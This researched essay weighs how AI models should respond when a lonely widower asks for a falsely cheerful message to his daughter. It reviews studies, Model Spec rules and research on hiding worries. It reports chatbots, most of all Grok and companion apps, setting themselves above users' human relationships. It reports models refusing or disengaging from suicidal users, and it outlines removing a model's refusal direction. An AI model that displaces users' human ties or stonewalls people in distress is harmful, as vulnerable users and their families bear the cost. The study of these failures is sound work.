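Sophie and Adam used ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI says it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to distress. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products from mid-2026. The researchers used a language model to play six invented people in crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each character had two versions, one with passive suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with two companion apps, Character.AI (in three personas) and Replika,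 and with four general chatbots. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful and seven protective kinds of behaviour.

One of the harmful kinds, which the researchers call human connection displacement, is close to what the Raines allege. They count a reply if it presents the chatbot as exclusive or superior to human relationships, or belittles the people who support the user. The table shows the average number of times this happened per conversation.

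| Product | Passive thoughts | Explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 2.42 | 2.70 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| Replika | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.65 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

With all nine kinds of harmful behaviour combined, the companion apps did far worse than most of the general chatbots. Between 77% and 93% of their conversations contained at least five harmful instances, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Displacement, however, was most common in Grok. When the user had passive thoughts and no plan, displacement was about as common in GPT-5.5 as in the Character.AI personas, and it made up most of the harmful behaviour that the judge found in GPT-5.5's replies at that stage.

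The widower would be at that stage after his remark about not waking up. The character most like him, the 68-year-old widow, also received more displacing replies than any other, averaging 3.58 per conversation when she had passive thoughts and 3.79 when she had a plan. A company could therefore make its chatbot much safer for someone with a plan and still give a lonely older person the impression that the chatbot is better company than her children.

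The general chatbots also encouraged people to seek human support much more often than the companion apps. They averaged 3.58 encouragements per conversation when the user had passive thoughts and 5.50 when the user had a plan, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 for the companion apps. Liao and colleagues counted encouragement and displacement separately, and a single conversation could contain both. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a chatbot can give good advice in one reply and bad advice in another.

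Helping with a farewell message after a user has expressed intent falls under a broader category of help with steps towards suicide. GPT-5.5 almost never did anything in that category, averaging 0.02 instances per conversation when the user had a plan. That is encouraging after what happened with Sophie's note, although the simulated users may rarely have asked for a note.

These results come from simulated users and an AI judge made by the same company as GPT-5.5. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of each behaviour but not the judge's individual verdicts. The conversations lasted 20 turns, whereas Sophie and Adam confided in ChatGPT for months. Most importantly, the researchers had no category for advice on hiding distress from relatives. If a chatbot had told the 13-year-old how to keep something from her parents, the results would not show it separately. They therefore do not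 show how often products from 2026 coach users to hide distress.

### How far a refusal should go

Under a strict version of this view, the assistant would refuse to write any message that makes a person sound better than they feel. It would refuse to help a widower after an ordinary lonely week, or an 88-year-old who didn't want her son to move her out of her home. Their families would learn little they needed to know, and the users would lose harmless help.

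A narrower version of this view is more convincing. The assistant would never advise a user against telling someone, coach them in keeping a relative from finding out, or write "all well" for a person who has said in the same conversation that they would rather not wake up. It would still write a cheerful message for someone who has had a lonely week. Months of low mood are a harder case, because a rule based on what the user has said can't separate them from one bad week if the user hasn't mentioned them.

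Defenders can reply even to the narrow version that families learn nothing from a refusal. ChatGPT refused twice to write Sophie's note, and her parents learned nothing from either refusal. A third would rightly have kept ChatGPT's words out of the note, but it wouldn't have informed her parents either.

People who want relatives to have a chance to notice distress need the assistant to do more than refuse to help hide it. Whiteside would have asked Sophie why she couldn't tell her therapist or someone else, and helped her find a way to say it. She would also have told Sophie that many people in her position had found someone they could trust after thinking it was completely impossible.

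## The view that the assistant should help but speak up to the user

People who hold the middle view want an assistant to ask the kind of question that Whiteside would have asked Sophie. They think it should help the widower with his message and keep his confidence, but also tell him privately what the cheerful version hides from his daughter.

This view accepts the defenders' claim that the father knows his daughter better than the assistant does. It also accepts the critics' claim that a helper that has read the honest draft shouldn't act as if it hadn't.

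### Five ways to respond

The assistant could respond to the widower in at least five ways. The wording in the table is invented.

| Response | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Write it as asked | To his daughter: "Hello love! All well here, having a lovely restful week. What's your news?" |
| Write it and add one remark | The same message, and then to him: "You're not sleeping much and you haven't been out since Tuesday. That sounds hard, and she won't know it from this. Is there anyone you'd like to tell?" |
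| Offer a version that is true but private | To his daughter: "Hello love, I've been thinking of you. It's very quiet here, so I'd love to hear your news. Ring me when you have a minute?" |
| Decline only the false sentence | The true version, and then to him: "I haven't written that all is well, because you told me you'd rather not wake up. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" |
| Decline altogether | To him: "I'm sorry, I can't help with a message that hides how you feel from your daughter." |

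Whether the assistant simply writes the message or declines to, it ignores what the user wrote about his week. The middle view, that the assistant should help but also speak up, was designed to avoid this.

The remark in the second response repeats only what he typed. "You must be so lonely without your wife" would be a guess, and he might find it presumptuous. OpenAI warns its models against pretending to know what a user is going through or offering unrealistic reassurance. Its recommended reply to someone who feels a little lonely is short and friendly, and ends by asking what would help most. In its example of a bad reply, the assistant wishes it could be there to hold the user.

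The true but private version hides nearly as much from his daughter as the false one, and she could still think he is fine. But it gives her no false reason to put off a visit, and in it he asks her to ring, so she might hear in his voice what he left out of the text. He would also have nothing to take back if he decided to tell her more next week. Its weakness is that he may not want a call, for the same reason he wanted a cheerful message.

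### Which response suits which week

If a user has only had a lonely week, then on this view the assistant should write the cheerful message he asked for and add one remark about his feelings. The message does little harm, and the remark takes a few seconds to read. The assistant should give him both at once, so that he doesn't have to discuss his feelings to get the message. He can ignore the remark, or answer it if he wants to.

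He may have been low for months. The assistant can't tell this from the draft, so it has to start the same way. It could turn the remark into a question, such as "Has it been like this for a while?" If he says it has been since Christmas, the assistant should offer the true version first and suggest that he talk to a doctor, but still write the cheerful one if he prefers it. The case for speaking up is stronger here because a run of cheerful messages misleads his daughter more than a single one and is harder to correct. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might not need to ask, because it may have already written a dozen such messages for him.

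If the user has said that he would rather not wake up, the assistant should respond to that before it turns to the message. It should ask him directly about suicide, decline to write that all is well, and offer to write a truthful message instead. If he has a plan, the assistant should urge him to get help immediately and leave the message for later. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not bring on suicidal thoughts, as many people fear, and may reduce them.

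He might answer that he was only tired and says such things now and then. This could well be true, since wishes like his often come and go. People who hold the middle view could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should then write "all well". It is safer to keep offering the true version, which does him little harm if he is telling the truth and gives his daughter a reason to ring if he isn't.

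Under both the middle view and the narrower version of the opposing view, the assistant should refuse to write "all well" for this man. The middle view also requires the assistant to ask him about his remark.

### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 contains several rules that come close to the middle view. Under the heading "Respect real-world ties", the company requires its assistant to "support the user's connection to the wider world" and forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can switch it off. In one example, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand. In the recommended reply, the assistant suggests telling the friends so, or talking to someone else the user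 trusts.

This rule is about the assistant's own relationship with the user. Telling the widower that his daughter wouldn't understand would break it, but writing her a cheerful message doesn't obviously do so.

The rule about briefly raising a conflict with a user's long-term goals is weaker, because users can override it through context alone. It also bars the assistant from becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who is fed up with their job and wants a resignation letter for the next day. The recommended reply holds the letter back because the user has said before that they are saving for a home and want a stable income. OpenAI counts simply writing the letter as a mistake. Holding back the widower's message would be more intrusive than the middle view recommends for a lonely week. It would also be harder to justify than holding back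 the letter, because he can correct a text to his daughter much more easily than he could undo a resignation.

The rules are stricter about suicide. The assistant must respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user never mentions suicide. OpenAI's example of an indirect signal is "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good", a near-textbook expression of perceived burdensomeness. The widower's remark is at least as direct. In conversations about mental health, the assistant should also never "change or quit the conversation", which counts against a reply that only refuses.

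One of OpenAI's examples is a request for coached concealment, in which a user who hates their body asks how to starve themselves without others noticing. In the recommended reply, the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings, says that neither starving nor hiding it is healthy, and offers to suggest alternatives. This is much like declining only the harmful part of the widower's request.

The rules also support keeping his confidence, since the assistant should by default treat private things a user tells it as confidential. In another example, a frightened user reports a stranger outside their home at night, and OpenAI considers it overstepping for the assistant to announce that it is contacting the police. Whether the company itself should alert someone is a separate question.

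OpenAI could have gone further and trained its models to refuse requests that seem bad for families. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model that chose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would be judging morality very broadly. The middle view largely avoids this problem, since the assistant gives its opinion and the user decides.

Assistants don't always follow their written rules. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an updated GPT-5 followed its guidelines in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Yet in tests by Liao and colleagues, a later model, GPT-5.5, often set itself above the user's human relationships or belittled them. The two tests used different conversations and definitions, so the results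 don't contradict each other. But a father relying on the rule about real-world ties can't be sure that every reply will follow it.

### Whether teenagers get stricter rules

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the four commitments behind them, which include "Put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals" and promoting real-world support by encouraging offline relationships. The company also promises extra care with requests to keep secrets, which is weaker than a ban.

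News reports suggest that the principles set a firmer rule against coaching people to hide unsafe behaviour. According to Fox News, the assistant should avoid advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour from caregivers, even if the teenager presents the request as fiction. CDO Magazine reports that the rules prohibit such advice.

It is less clear how this applies to a message home. A 15-year-old who asks how to keep self-harm from her mother is asking for advice the rule clearly covers. A 15-year-old at boarding school who wants to sound cheerful after a lonely week isn't hiding any unsafe behaviour, and an assistant could treat her much as it would treat the widower. A teenager who has suicidal thoughts but hasn't acted on them falls between these cases, since a thought isn't strictly behaviour. The commitment to put safety first suggests that the assistant shouldn't help her write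 "all fine".

OpenAI has since tightened the rules in other ways. It announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in users under 18 or imply that it has feelings. Users get the teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. A teenager whom the system takes for an adult would get the adult rules, under which ChatGPT defers more to what the user wants.

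Critics quoted by Fox News doubt that written principles are enough. They point out that earlier versions of the *Model Spec* banned excessive agreeableness, but the models kept mirroring users in harmful ways.

### When models refuse

The middle view relies on the claim that refusing to write a sentence is different from refusing to deal with a person. In October 2026, *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues) tested how eight language models responded to posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection built for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X.

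In a two-by-two design, models received each post with or without a label describing its content, such as burdensomeness or self-harm, and with or without a response protocol that clinicians had helped write. The protocol has three levels of concern. At the lowest, the model responds with empathy and avoids needless talk of crisis. At the middle level, it also checks directly whether the person is safe and encourages them to seek support. At the highest, it puts immediate safety first, gives crisis resources and tries to connect the person with people they trust.

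Another model then judged whether each reply was a refusal, which included sending the person elsewhere without engaging with what they had written. It also checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing uncritically. The table shows how many replies had at least one fault.

| | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
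| **Without a label** | 17.8% to 63.9% of replies to Reddit posts, depending on the model | Significantly fewer in 22 of 24 comparisons |
| **With a label** | On Reddit posts, significantly more for four of the eight models and significantly fewer for none | Significantly fewer in all 24 comparisons, down to 1.9% to 3.3% on Reddit posts |

Without a label or the protocol, only a few models refused often. Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9%. Most of the others hardly ever refused, but many of their replies had faults, often because they gave too little attention to what the person had disclosed.

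Labels made models engage more but didn't make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Gemma-3-27B became more attentive to the posts from X, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. These errors included suggesting irrelevant support services and advising escalation when it wasn't appropriate. So an assistant needs both to recognise that the widower may be suicidal and to respond appropriately.

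Goel and colleagues also looked inside some of the models to find out why they refuse. They compared the models' internal activity on ordinary harmful requests and on harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm:

refusal direction = (average activity on harmful requests) − (average activity on harmless requests)

In the two models that refused most, activity along this direction also predicted which posts from distressed people they would refuse. When the researchers removed the direction from Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%. This suggests that the model was refusing people in distress partly through the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests, though it doesn't prove that the model mistakes one for the other. Removing the direction made the replies worse overall, raising the share with faults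 from 48.2% to 71.9%.

Refusing to give self-harm instructions withholds something dangerous, but when someone says they want to die, there may be nothing to withhold, and a refusal leaves the most important thing they said unanswered. A reply that contains only a helpline number can do the same. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend that assistants set firm limits on harmful help while continuing to engage with the person's distress. In the widower's case, the assistant would decline to write "all well" but still talk to him about not wanting to wake up.

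The study didn't test requests to reword a message. Each model received a single post, and most of the models were small or fairly old. The judge was also a language model, and lower scores for faults don't show that a suicidal person would have found the reply helpful.

Judd and colleagues studied longer conversations, though with only one model, OLMo-2-32b. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors one at a time, including hopelessness and an earlier suicide attempt. They rated 829 replies. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. A person could take this as a sign that they had said too much. An assistant with this fault would respond well enough when the widower described his lonely week, but become more distant as he described the months before.

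### Whether speaking up becomes nagging

A man who writes to his daughter every Sunday might get the same gentle remark each time. He would soon skip over it, as Reiley thinks Sophie did with much of ChatGPT's advice, or stop writing an honest draft first. The usual reply is that the assistant should speak up once, drop the subject if he isn't interested, and raise it again only if he tells it something new, such as that he has stopped eating properly. This works only if the assistant remembers its earlier remark.

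Even a single remark will often go to someone who doesn't need it. OpenAI acknowledges that a system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the rare conversations that involve real danger. In a made-up example, 1,000 people ask for a cheerful message, and 50 of them have been low for months. The assistant speaks up to 240 people, including 40 of those 50. If one in ten of the 40 then tells somebody, four people benefit. But if one in 20 of the other 200 is annoyed enough to stop being honest with the assistant, that makes ten people whose next bad patch might be serious.

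The view works only if the assistant's remark is easy to ignore and rarely puts people off. Some evidence links a chatbot's suggestion to contact a friend with users doing so. But finding good wording is hard even for specialists. OpenAI found that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Whether the user will just switch tools

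If the assistant won't write "all well", the widower can paste his draft into another app or type the two words himself. People who hold the middle view mostly accept this, because they aren't trying to make the message impossible to send, and he will have read the assistant's remark before he leaves. After an ordinary lonely week, he has little reason to leave, since the assistant writes what he asked for.

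The objection is more serious for the man who would rather not wake up. If he moves to another tool, he leaves the only assistant he has told, and the new one has just a sad draft and a request to brighten it. This is a good reason to refuse as little as possible, because he is less likely to leave if he gets a warm, usable message with one sentence missing than if he gets a refusal. But this view offers no way to stop him if he is determined to hide how he feels.

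### Editors that see one message

Many people edit messages with a button in an email program or on a phone keyboard. Such an editor may receive only the draft, so it would have no record that the widower had told a chatbot that morning that he would rather not wake up. It may also return only the rewritten text, which leaves nowhere to put a private remark to the user.

OpenAI's rules treat such tools differently from a chat. When a program will use the output directly, the assistant should return only the requested output, without comment. In the company's example, a user in a chat asks for a small change to code that contains a mistake, and the assistant should make the change and point out the mistake. If the instruction is to output only the code, the assistant should make the change and leave the mistake in place without mentioning it. An email editor built this way would return the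 widower's cheerful message without comment.

Even when an editor sees only one message, it can follow OpenAI's rule that an assistant editing text should change only what the user asked it to change. If the widower asks for better spelling, the editor should therefore keep the mention of Tuesday. If he asks for something cheerful, the company that makes the editor could have it offer two versions, one of them true, and let him choose.

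An editor can also respond when the draft itself suggests the user is in danger. OpenAI allows the assistant to break a required format if the format leaves no room for a response that a more important rule requires. So if the widower had typed "I'd rather not wake up" and pressed a button marked "more cheerful", the editor could respond to him instead of rewriting the line to sound cheerful.

Editing tools would have more context if they could read a user's chatbot conversations, but few people who had confided in a chatbot would want their email program to read what they said. Fear of being watched already keeps some people from telling a doctor, and it could then keep them from telling the chatbot too. Under the middle view, tools that see only one message should therefore mainly edit carefully and offer a choice of versions.

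## What hiding worries does to both people

Research on protective buffering, or hiding worries to protect someone else, can help predict whether the widower's cheerful message would spare his daughter and how it would affect him. Psychologists have studied buffering since the 1990s, almost always in couples where one partner is seriously ill. Most studies link it to more distress or a less happy relationship, often for both people. Some find no link, and one of the larger studies found small benefits.

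### How researchers measure buffering

Before Coyne and Smith studied heart attack patients and their partners, stress research had mostly looked at how people dealt with their own stress. Besides protective buffering and active engagement, Coyne, Smith and their colleague Fiske described overprotection, in which a partner underestimates what the patient can do and gives unnecessary help or restricts their activities. A wife who tells her husband she isn't worried about his heart is buffering. If she won't let him carry the shopping, she is overprotecting him. Partners who do one often do the other. Falconier and Kuhn cite a study of people with chronic lung disease that accounted for both behaviours and found that only buffering was associated with patients' distress.

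Coyne and Smith wrote a questionnaire to measure these behaviours. Later researchers have asked about buffering in two ways. Kroemeke and Sobczyk-Kruszelnicka (2019), in *Protective Buffering and Individual and Relational Adjustment Following Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, asked people about their own buffering that day. Lyons, Gorman and colleagues (2022), in *Active Engagement, Protective Buffering, and Depressive Symptoms in Young-Midlife Couples Surviving Cancer*, asked people about the buffering they saw in their partner.

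| Buffering a person reports doing | Buffering a person perceives in a partner |
|---|---|
| "I avoided everything that could upset him/her" | "My partner tries to hide his or her worries about me" |
| "I showed strength in his/her presence" | "My partner just waves my worries aside" |
| "I did not let him/her notice how bad and depressed I really felt" | "My partner tries to act like nothing is the matter" |

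Someone might show strength because they really are coping well, so the wording of the statements on the left could make buffering look healthier than it is. Someone whose partner waves their worries aside may feel dismissed rather than protected, so the wording on the right could make buffering look worse than it is.

Asking people about their own hiding and asking about their partner's also measure different behaviour, because people can only report a partner's hiding if they notice it. *Intrapersonal and interpersonal consequences of protective buffering among cancer patients and caregivers* (Langer, Brown and Syrjala, 2009) found only moderate agreement between how much one partner reported buffering and how much the other felt buffered. The two measures can also be linked to opposite outcomes. In a study of heart patients reviewed by Kroemeke and Sobczyk-Kruszelnicka, patients whose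 spouses reported more buffering had more depressive symptoms six months later, but patients who perceived more buffering had fewer. In another study they review, of couples who weren't facing illness, people who kept secrets from their spouse were happier with the marriage, while people who thought their spouse was keeping secrets were less happy.

The widower's daughter will probably read his cheerful text without suspecting anything. Studies in which people report hiding their own worries therefore fit her situation better than studies in which people notice someone else hiding theirs.

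### The actor-partner model

Measuring the effect on each person is difficult because both may be hiding something and because their moods are related. *Distress in couples coping with cancer* (2008), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.29 between patients' distress and their partners'. If a researcher compared only how much wives hid their worries with how distressed their husbands were, part of any link might come from the husbands hiding their own worries.

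The *actor-partner interdependence model* deals with this by estimating the results for both people together:

patient's distress = baseline + *a* × (patient's buffering) + *p* × (partner's buffering) + other influences

partner's distress = baseline + *b* × (partner's buffering) + *q* × (patient's buffering) + other influences

Here the *actor effects*, *a* and *b*, link a person's buffering to their own distress, and the *partner effects*, *p* and *q*, link it to the other person's distress. The model also allows the other influences on the two people's distress to be related, since a bad scan result will upset both of them.

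Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.5 and *q* is −0.2. Each extra point of buffering by the patient then goes with half a point more distress for the patient and a fifth of a point less for the partner. Hiding would be a real sacrifice, but it would hurt the patient more than it helped the partner. If *q* were +0.2 instead, more buffering would go with more distress for both people. In his request, the widower assumes that *q* is negative. Despite the name, an actor or partner "effect" is only a statistical link and doesn't by itself show that hiding caused anything.

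### Couples facing cancer

*Hiding worries from one's spouse*, an early study, followed 121 cancer patients, 37 of them men, and their spouses. The couples filled in questionnaires twice, three months apart. Women who hid their worries were more distressed the second time, whether they were patients or patients' wives. They also did more to avoid thinking about the cancer. Hiding worries didn't have the intended effect on the partner.

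For *Protective Buffering and Psychological Distress Among Couples Coping With Breast Cancer*, Manne, Norton and colleagues (2007) surveyed 235 women with early breast cancer and their partners three times over 18 months. The researchers expected buffering, or hiding worries from a partner, to do more harm in happier relationships. It predicted more distress only among women who were more satisfied with their relationship. The link between a woman's buffering and her partner's distress also depended on how satisfied the partner was.

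A possible reason is that a partner in a good relationship would probably have comforted the woman, so she loses more by hiding her fears than a woman with a dismissive partner does. If the same is true of parents and children, the closer the widower and his daughter are, the more he stands to lose by sending his cheerful message. The Norwegian mother who kept things back to stay on polite terms with her children may have lost little by it.

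Langer and colleagues studied 80 people having a stem cell transplant, and their spouses. This treatment, usually for a blood cancer, destroys a patient's blood-forming cells with chemotherapy or radiation and then replaces them. The couples answered questions before the transplant and again 50 days after it. At the second survey, people who hid more worries from their spouse had poorer mental health and were less satisfied with their relationship. The same was true of people who felt their spouse was hiding more worries from them. The link with mental health was clearest in patients.

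They also asked people whether they hid their worries to protect their partner or themselves. Patients who hid worries before the transplant mainly to protect their partner became more satisfied with the relationship over time. But when patients did this after the transplant, their partners were less satisfied. The widower has the same protective motive, and these findings suggest that hiding his worries could make him feel better about his relationship with his daughter without making her feel better about it.

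Falconier and Kuhn found a similar pattern across illnesses in Western couples. In one study they reviewed, people with type 2 diabetes whose partners buffered them exercised less and had poorer blood sugar control. In another, people with lung cancer who buffered reported more severe pain, more fatigue and poorer mental health.

The average size of the harm is harder to estimate. The closest meta-analysis, *The Relationship of Dyadic Coping With Emotional Functioning*, covers all the ways couples with cancer help or hinder each other under stress, so its results don't isolate buffering. The 2023 review *Protective Buffering* covers research on adults with cancer and their adult family caregivers, but its question was how nurses could reduce buffering, which presupposes that they should.

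### Four weeks of diaries

The most detailed evidence in favour of buffering comes from Kroemeke and Sobczyk-Kruszelnicka, who also studied stem cell transplant patients. They recruited 200 patients at a Polish clinic, each with one caregiver. About three-quarters of the pairs were couples, and most of the others were a parent and child. For 28 evenings after the patient came home, the two separately recorded how much they had buffered that day, how they felt, and how the relationship was going.

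Daily records let researchers compare the same person on different days. The table shows the average difference in each measure for every point that someone's buffering was above their own usual level, on a scale from 3 to 12. The lowest and highest possible scores are in brackets.

| Who buffered more | Whose feelings | Relationship satisfaction (3–15) | Relationship stress (1–5) | Good mood (6–42) | Bad mood (6–42) |
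|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | +0.14 | −0.02 | +0.29 | −0.18 |
| Patient | Caregiver | +0.09 | No clear link | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Caregiver | Caregiver | +0.23 | −0.04 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| Caregiver | Patient | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

The patients are the closest match to the widower, since they too are in trouble and hiding it from a relative. On evenings when patients hid more of their worries than usual, both they and their caregivers felt slightly better, which supports the view that the assistant should write the message as asked. When caregivers hid more of their own worries, the patients they were trying to protect felt no better or worse that day.

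The differences were small. A patient who buffered three points more than usual, which is a lot on that scale, would on average score 0.9 points higher for good mood, and the caregiver would score 0.4 points higher, on a mood scale with a range of 36 points. Showing strength is also easier on a good day, so the good mood may have come before the buffering.

The researchers therefore checked whether buffering on one evening predicted how people felt on the next, after accounting for how they felt on the first evening. Almost all the links disappeared, but caregivers who had buffered more were still slightly more satisfied with the relationship, by 0.04 points for each point of buffering.

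The results for the pair's combined behaviour were less stable, so it would be hard to turn them into advice for a family. On the same day, people tended to be more satisfied with the relationship when one of the pair was hiding a lot and the other wasn't. But patients were more satisfied the next day if both had hidden a lot or both had hidden little.

These results are hard to reconcile with Langer and colleagues', because the treatment was the same and the timing was close. The Polish diaries ended about 46 days after the transplant on average. The Polish study compared people with themselves, which might explain part of the difference. A man who often hides his worries could be unhappier than one who rarely does, and still have his best evenings when he hides them. But in the Polish study, people who buffered more than others over the whole month were also more satisfied with the relationship,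 with correlations of 0.21 for patients and 0.25 for caregivers.

The questionnaire may be a better explanation, since one of its three statements is about showing strength. But an earlier diary study followed 58 heart patients and their spouses for 12 days, and both people tended to be in a worse mood on days with more buffering than usual. The Polish diaries, which cover one month, give good reason to doubt that buffering always does harm, but they are only weak evidence that it helps.

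### Other findings of benefit or no effect

Kroemeke and Sobczyk-Kruszelnicka also describe a study of heart attack patients in which those whose spouses buffered more were more confident about managing their recovery. A spouse who hides her fear might make it easier for a patient to believe he can climb the stairs again. But other studies of heart attack patients linked buffering to more distress later. Both findings could be true if patients gain confidence while worrying alone. The spouses in the first study were hiding fear from the person who was ill. The widower's daughter isn't recovering from anything, so it's less clear what his silence would make her more confident about doing.

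Very few studies look at buffering outside illness. In their review of research published before 2017, Falconier and Kuhn found only one, on Japanese couples with pre-school children. The study found no significant link between buffering and either well-being or relationship satisfaction. Buffering may matter less when the worries are ordinary, or it may work differently in Japan. A single study can't show which explanation is right, or rule out a modest effect that it missed.

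Telling a partner about everyday work worries may help. Slatcher (2010) measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in husbands and wives several times a day from a Saturday morning to a Monday evening. Wives had higher cortisol when they were worried about work, and also when their husbands were worried about theirs. Husbands' cortisol was linked only to their own worries. The link between work worries and cortisol was stronger in wives who were unhappy in their marriage and also disclosed little to their husbands.

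Manne and colleagues found almost the reverse, linking hiding to distress in women who were happy with their relationship. The studies measured different things, and a weekend of work worries is not comparable to 18 months of cancer. But together they make it risky to assume that hiding is harmless in one kind of family and harmful in another.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also appear to have found no effect in *The dyadic paradox of unmet supportive care needs and depression*. They surveyed 200 Chinese couples in which one spouse had colorectal cancer, and analysed the results with the actor-partner model. People with more unmet needs, such as needs for medical information or emotional support, were more depressed themselves (standardised actor effects of 0.28 for patients and 0.27 for their spouses). But one spouse's unmet needs didn't predict the other's depression (partner effects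 of 0.09 and −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero).

The survey didn't measure hiding, so this result doesn't show that hiding protects a spouse. Buffering came up in interviews with ten of the couples, and the researchers used it, calling it an "emotional firewall", to explain why one person's needs didn't seem to affect the other. One husband said he had been terrified by his wife's diagnosis but felt that as a man he couldn't show it. A patient said of her husband, "I really wish he would talk to me more," and added that knowing his thoughts would make her feel more grounded.

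If patients and spouses hid their worries from each other, it didn't keep their moods separate. Their depression scores had a correlation of 0.54, and taking their unmet needs into account reduced it only to 0.53. Their moods may have been linked because each sensed the other's distress, or because the same illness frightened them both.

### Whether hiding causes the distress

Nearly all of this research observes how people behave and feel without changing either. Hiding worries might cause distress, because it takes effort and leaves people without comfort, but distress might also lead people to hide their worries, since someone who feels fine has little to conceal.

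Kroemeke and Sobczyk-Kruszelnicka found some evidence for the second explanation when they tested both directions together. After an evening in a worse mood, patients buffered more the next day. The effect was small. A mood 10 points worse predicted 0.2 points more buffering. They also cite a study of breast cancer caregivers in which those who were more distressed at the start buffered more over the following year.

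The same analysis found one sign of harm to the protected person. When caregivers buffered more than usual, patients' good mood was lower the next day, by about 0.2 points for every three extra points of buffering. This effect is tiny, and with so many links tested, one or two could appear by chance. But it runs against the study's generally favourable results.

A worsening illness could also cause both the hiding and the distress. In *Hiding worries from one's spouse*, patients whose doctors expected them to die sooner buffered more. Such patients have more to be distressed about, whether or not they hide their worries. The Japanese couples with more serious problems also buffered more often.

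Following people over time gives some evidence of whether hiding worries increases distress. If two women with cancer are equally distressed in January, and the one who hides her worries is more distressed by July, her distress in January can't explain the difference. But she might have had more serious cancer to begin with.

Experiments could give a clearer answer. Some researchers have run them on people who hold back their feelings outside close relationships. According to Kroemeke and Sobczyk-Kruszelnicka, several of these experiments found that holding back can be useful in some conditions. Other research links it to worse mood, thinking, social life and physical health. To study families, researchers could train randomly chosen pairs to talk more openly and compare them with untrained pairs. This would test the effect of encouraging people to talk, which is close to what an assistant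 does when it speaks up to the user.

### Parents and adult children

The study closest to the widower's family is *Young Adult Caregiving Daughters and Diagnosed Mothers Navigating Breast Cancer Together* (Fisher, Campbell-Salome and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 39 American mothers in treatment for breast cancer and the daughters who helped care for them. The mothers were 51 on average and the daughters 23. In a survey, each woman rated how much she avoided talking to the other about subjects such as death, treatment and her own feelings.

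Daughters were less satisfied with the relationship when their mothers avoided more subjects (a correlation of −0.49), and mothers were less satisfied when their daughters did (−0.52). Mothers who avoided more subjects were also more depressed, tense, confused and tired. These links are strong but imprecise, because the study had only 39 pairs. The true value of the −0.52 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to −0.72. The researchers compared scores from a single survey and had too few pairs to use the actor-partner model, so they couldn't separate a mother's influence on her daughter from the daughter's influence on her.

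Avoiding a subject is also different from pretending to be well, although people can do both for the same reasons. One mother thought it was better to keep her pain and discomfort from her daughter than to burden her with it. An 18-year-old had asked her mother always to be honest about what was happening. Yet four mothers and eight daughters said avoidance helped them. One daughter would drop a subject when her mother didn't want to go on, and wait for her mother or a doctor to bring it up again.

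Jeyathevan, Cameron and colleagues (2019), in *Re-building relationships after a spinal cord injury*, interviewed 19 injured Canadians and 15 family caregivers, six of whom were parents of an injured adult. Participants described hiding worries mainly between spouses rather than between parents and children. This might mean that parents and children do it less, or that people who live less closely than spouses find it easier and have less to say about it.

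### From serious illness to a message home

In most of these studies, the person being protected already knew about the cancer or the heart attack. A husband whose wife hides her fear of dying can still drive her to chemotherapy. The widower's daughter may not know anything is wrong, so his message could hide the whole problem from her, not just his feelings about it.

Most of the people studied also lived together or saw each other often. They could notice a forced smile or a sleepless night, and part of the harm may come from sensing that a partner is holding back. A daughter reading a text from her father has much less to notice, especially if an assistant has written it well. She might avoid the strain of feeling shut out, but she would also be less likely to ask what was wrong, and her father would miss any comfort she might have given him.

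The amount of hiding is also very different. Manne and colleagues followed couples for 18 months, and even the diaries covered 28 evenings. One cheerful message after a lonely week is much less hiding, and nothing in this research suggests it would do either person lasting harm. A father who has been low for months and sends a cheerful message every Sunday is more like the people in these studies, so the results give an assistant more reason to raise the issue with him than with a man who has had one bad week.

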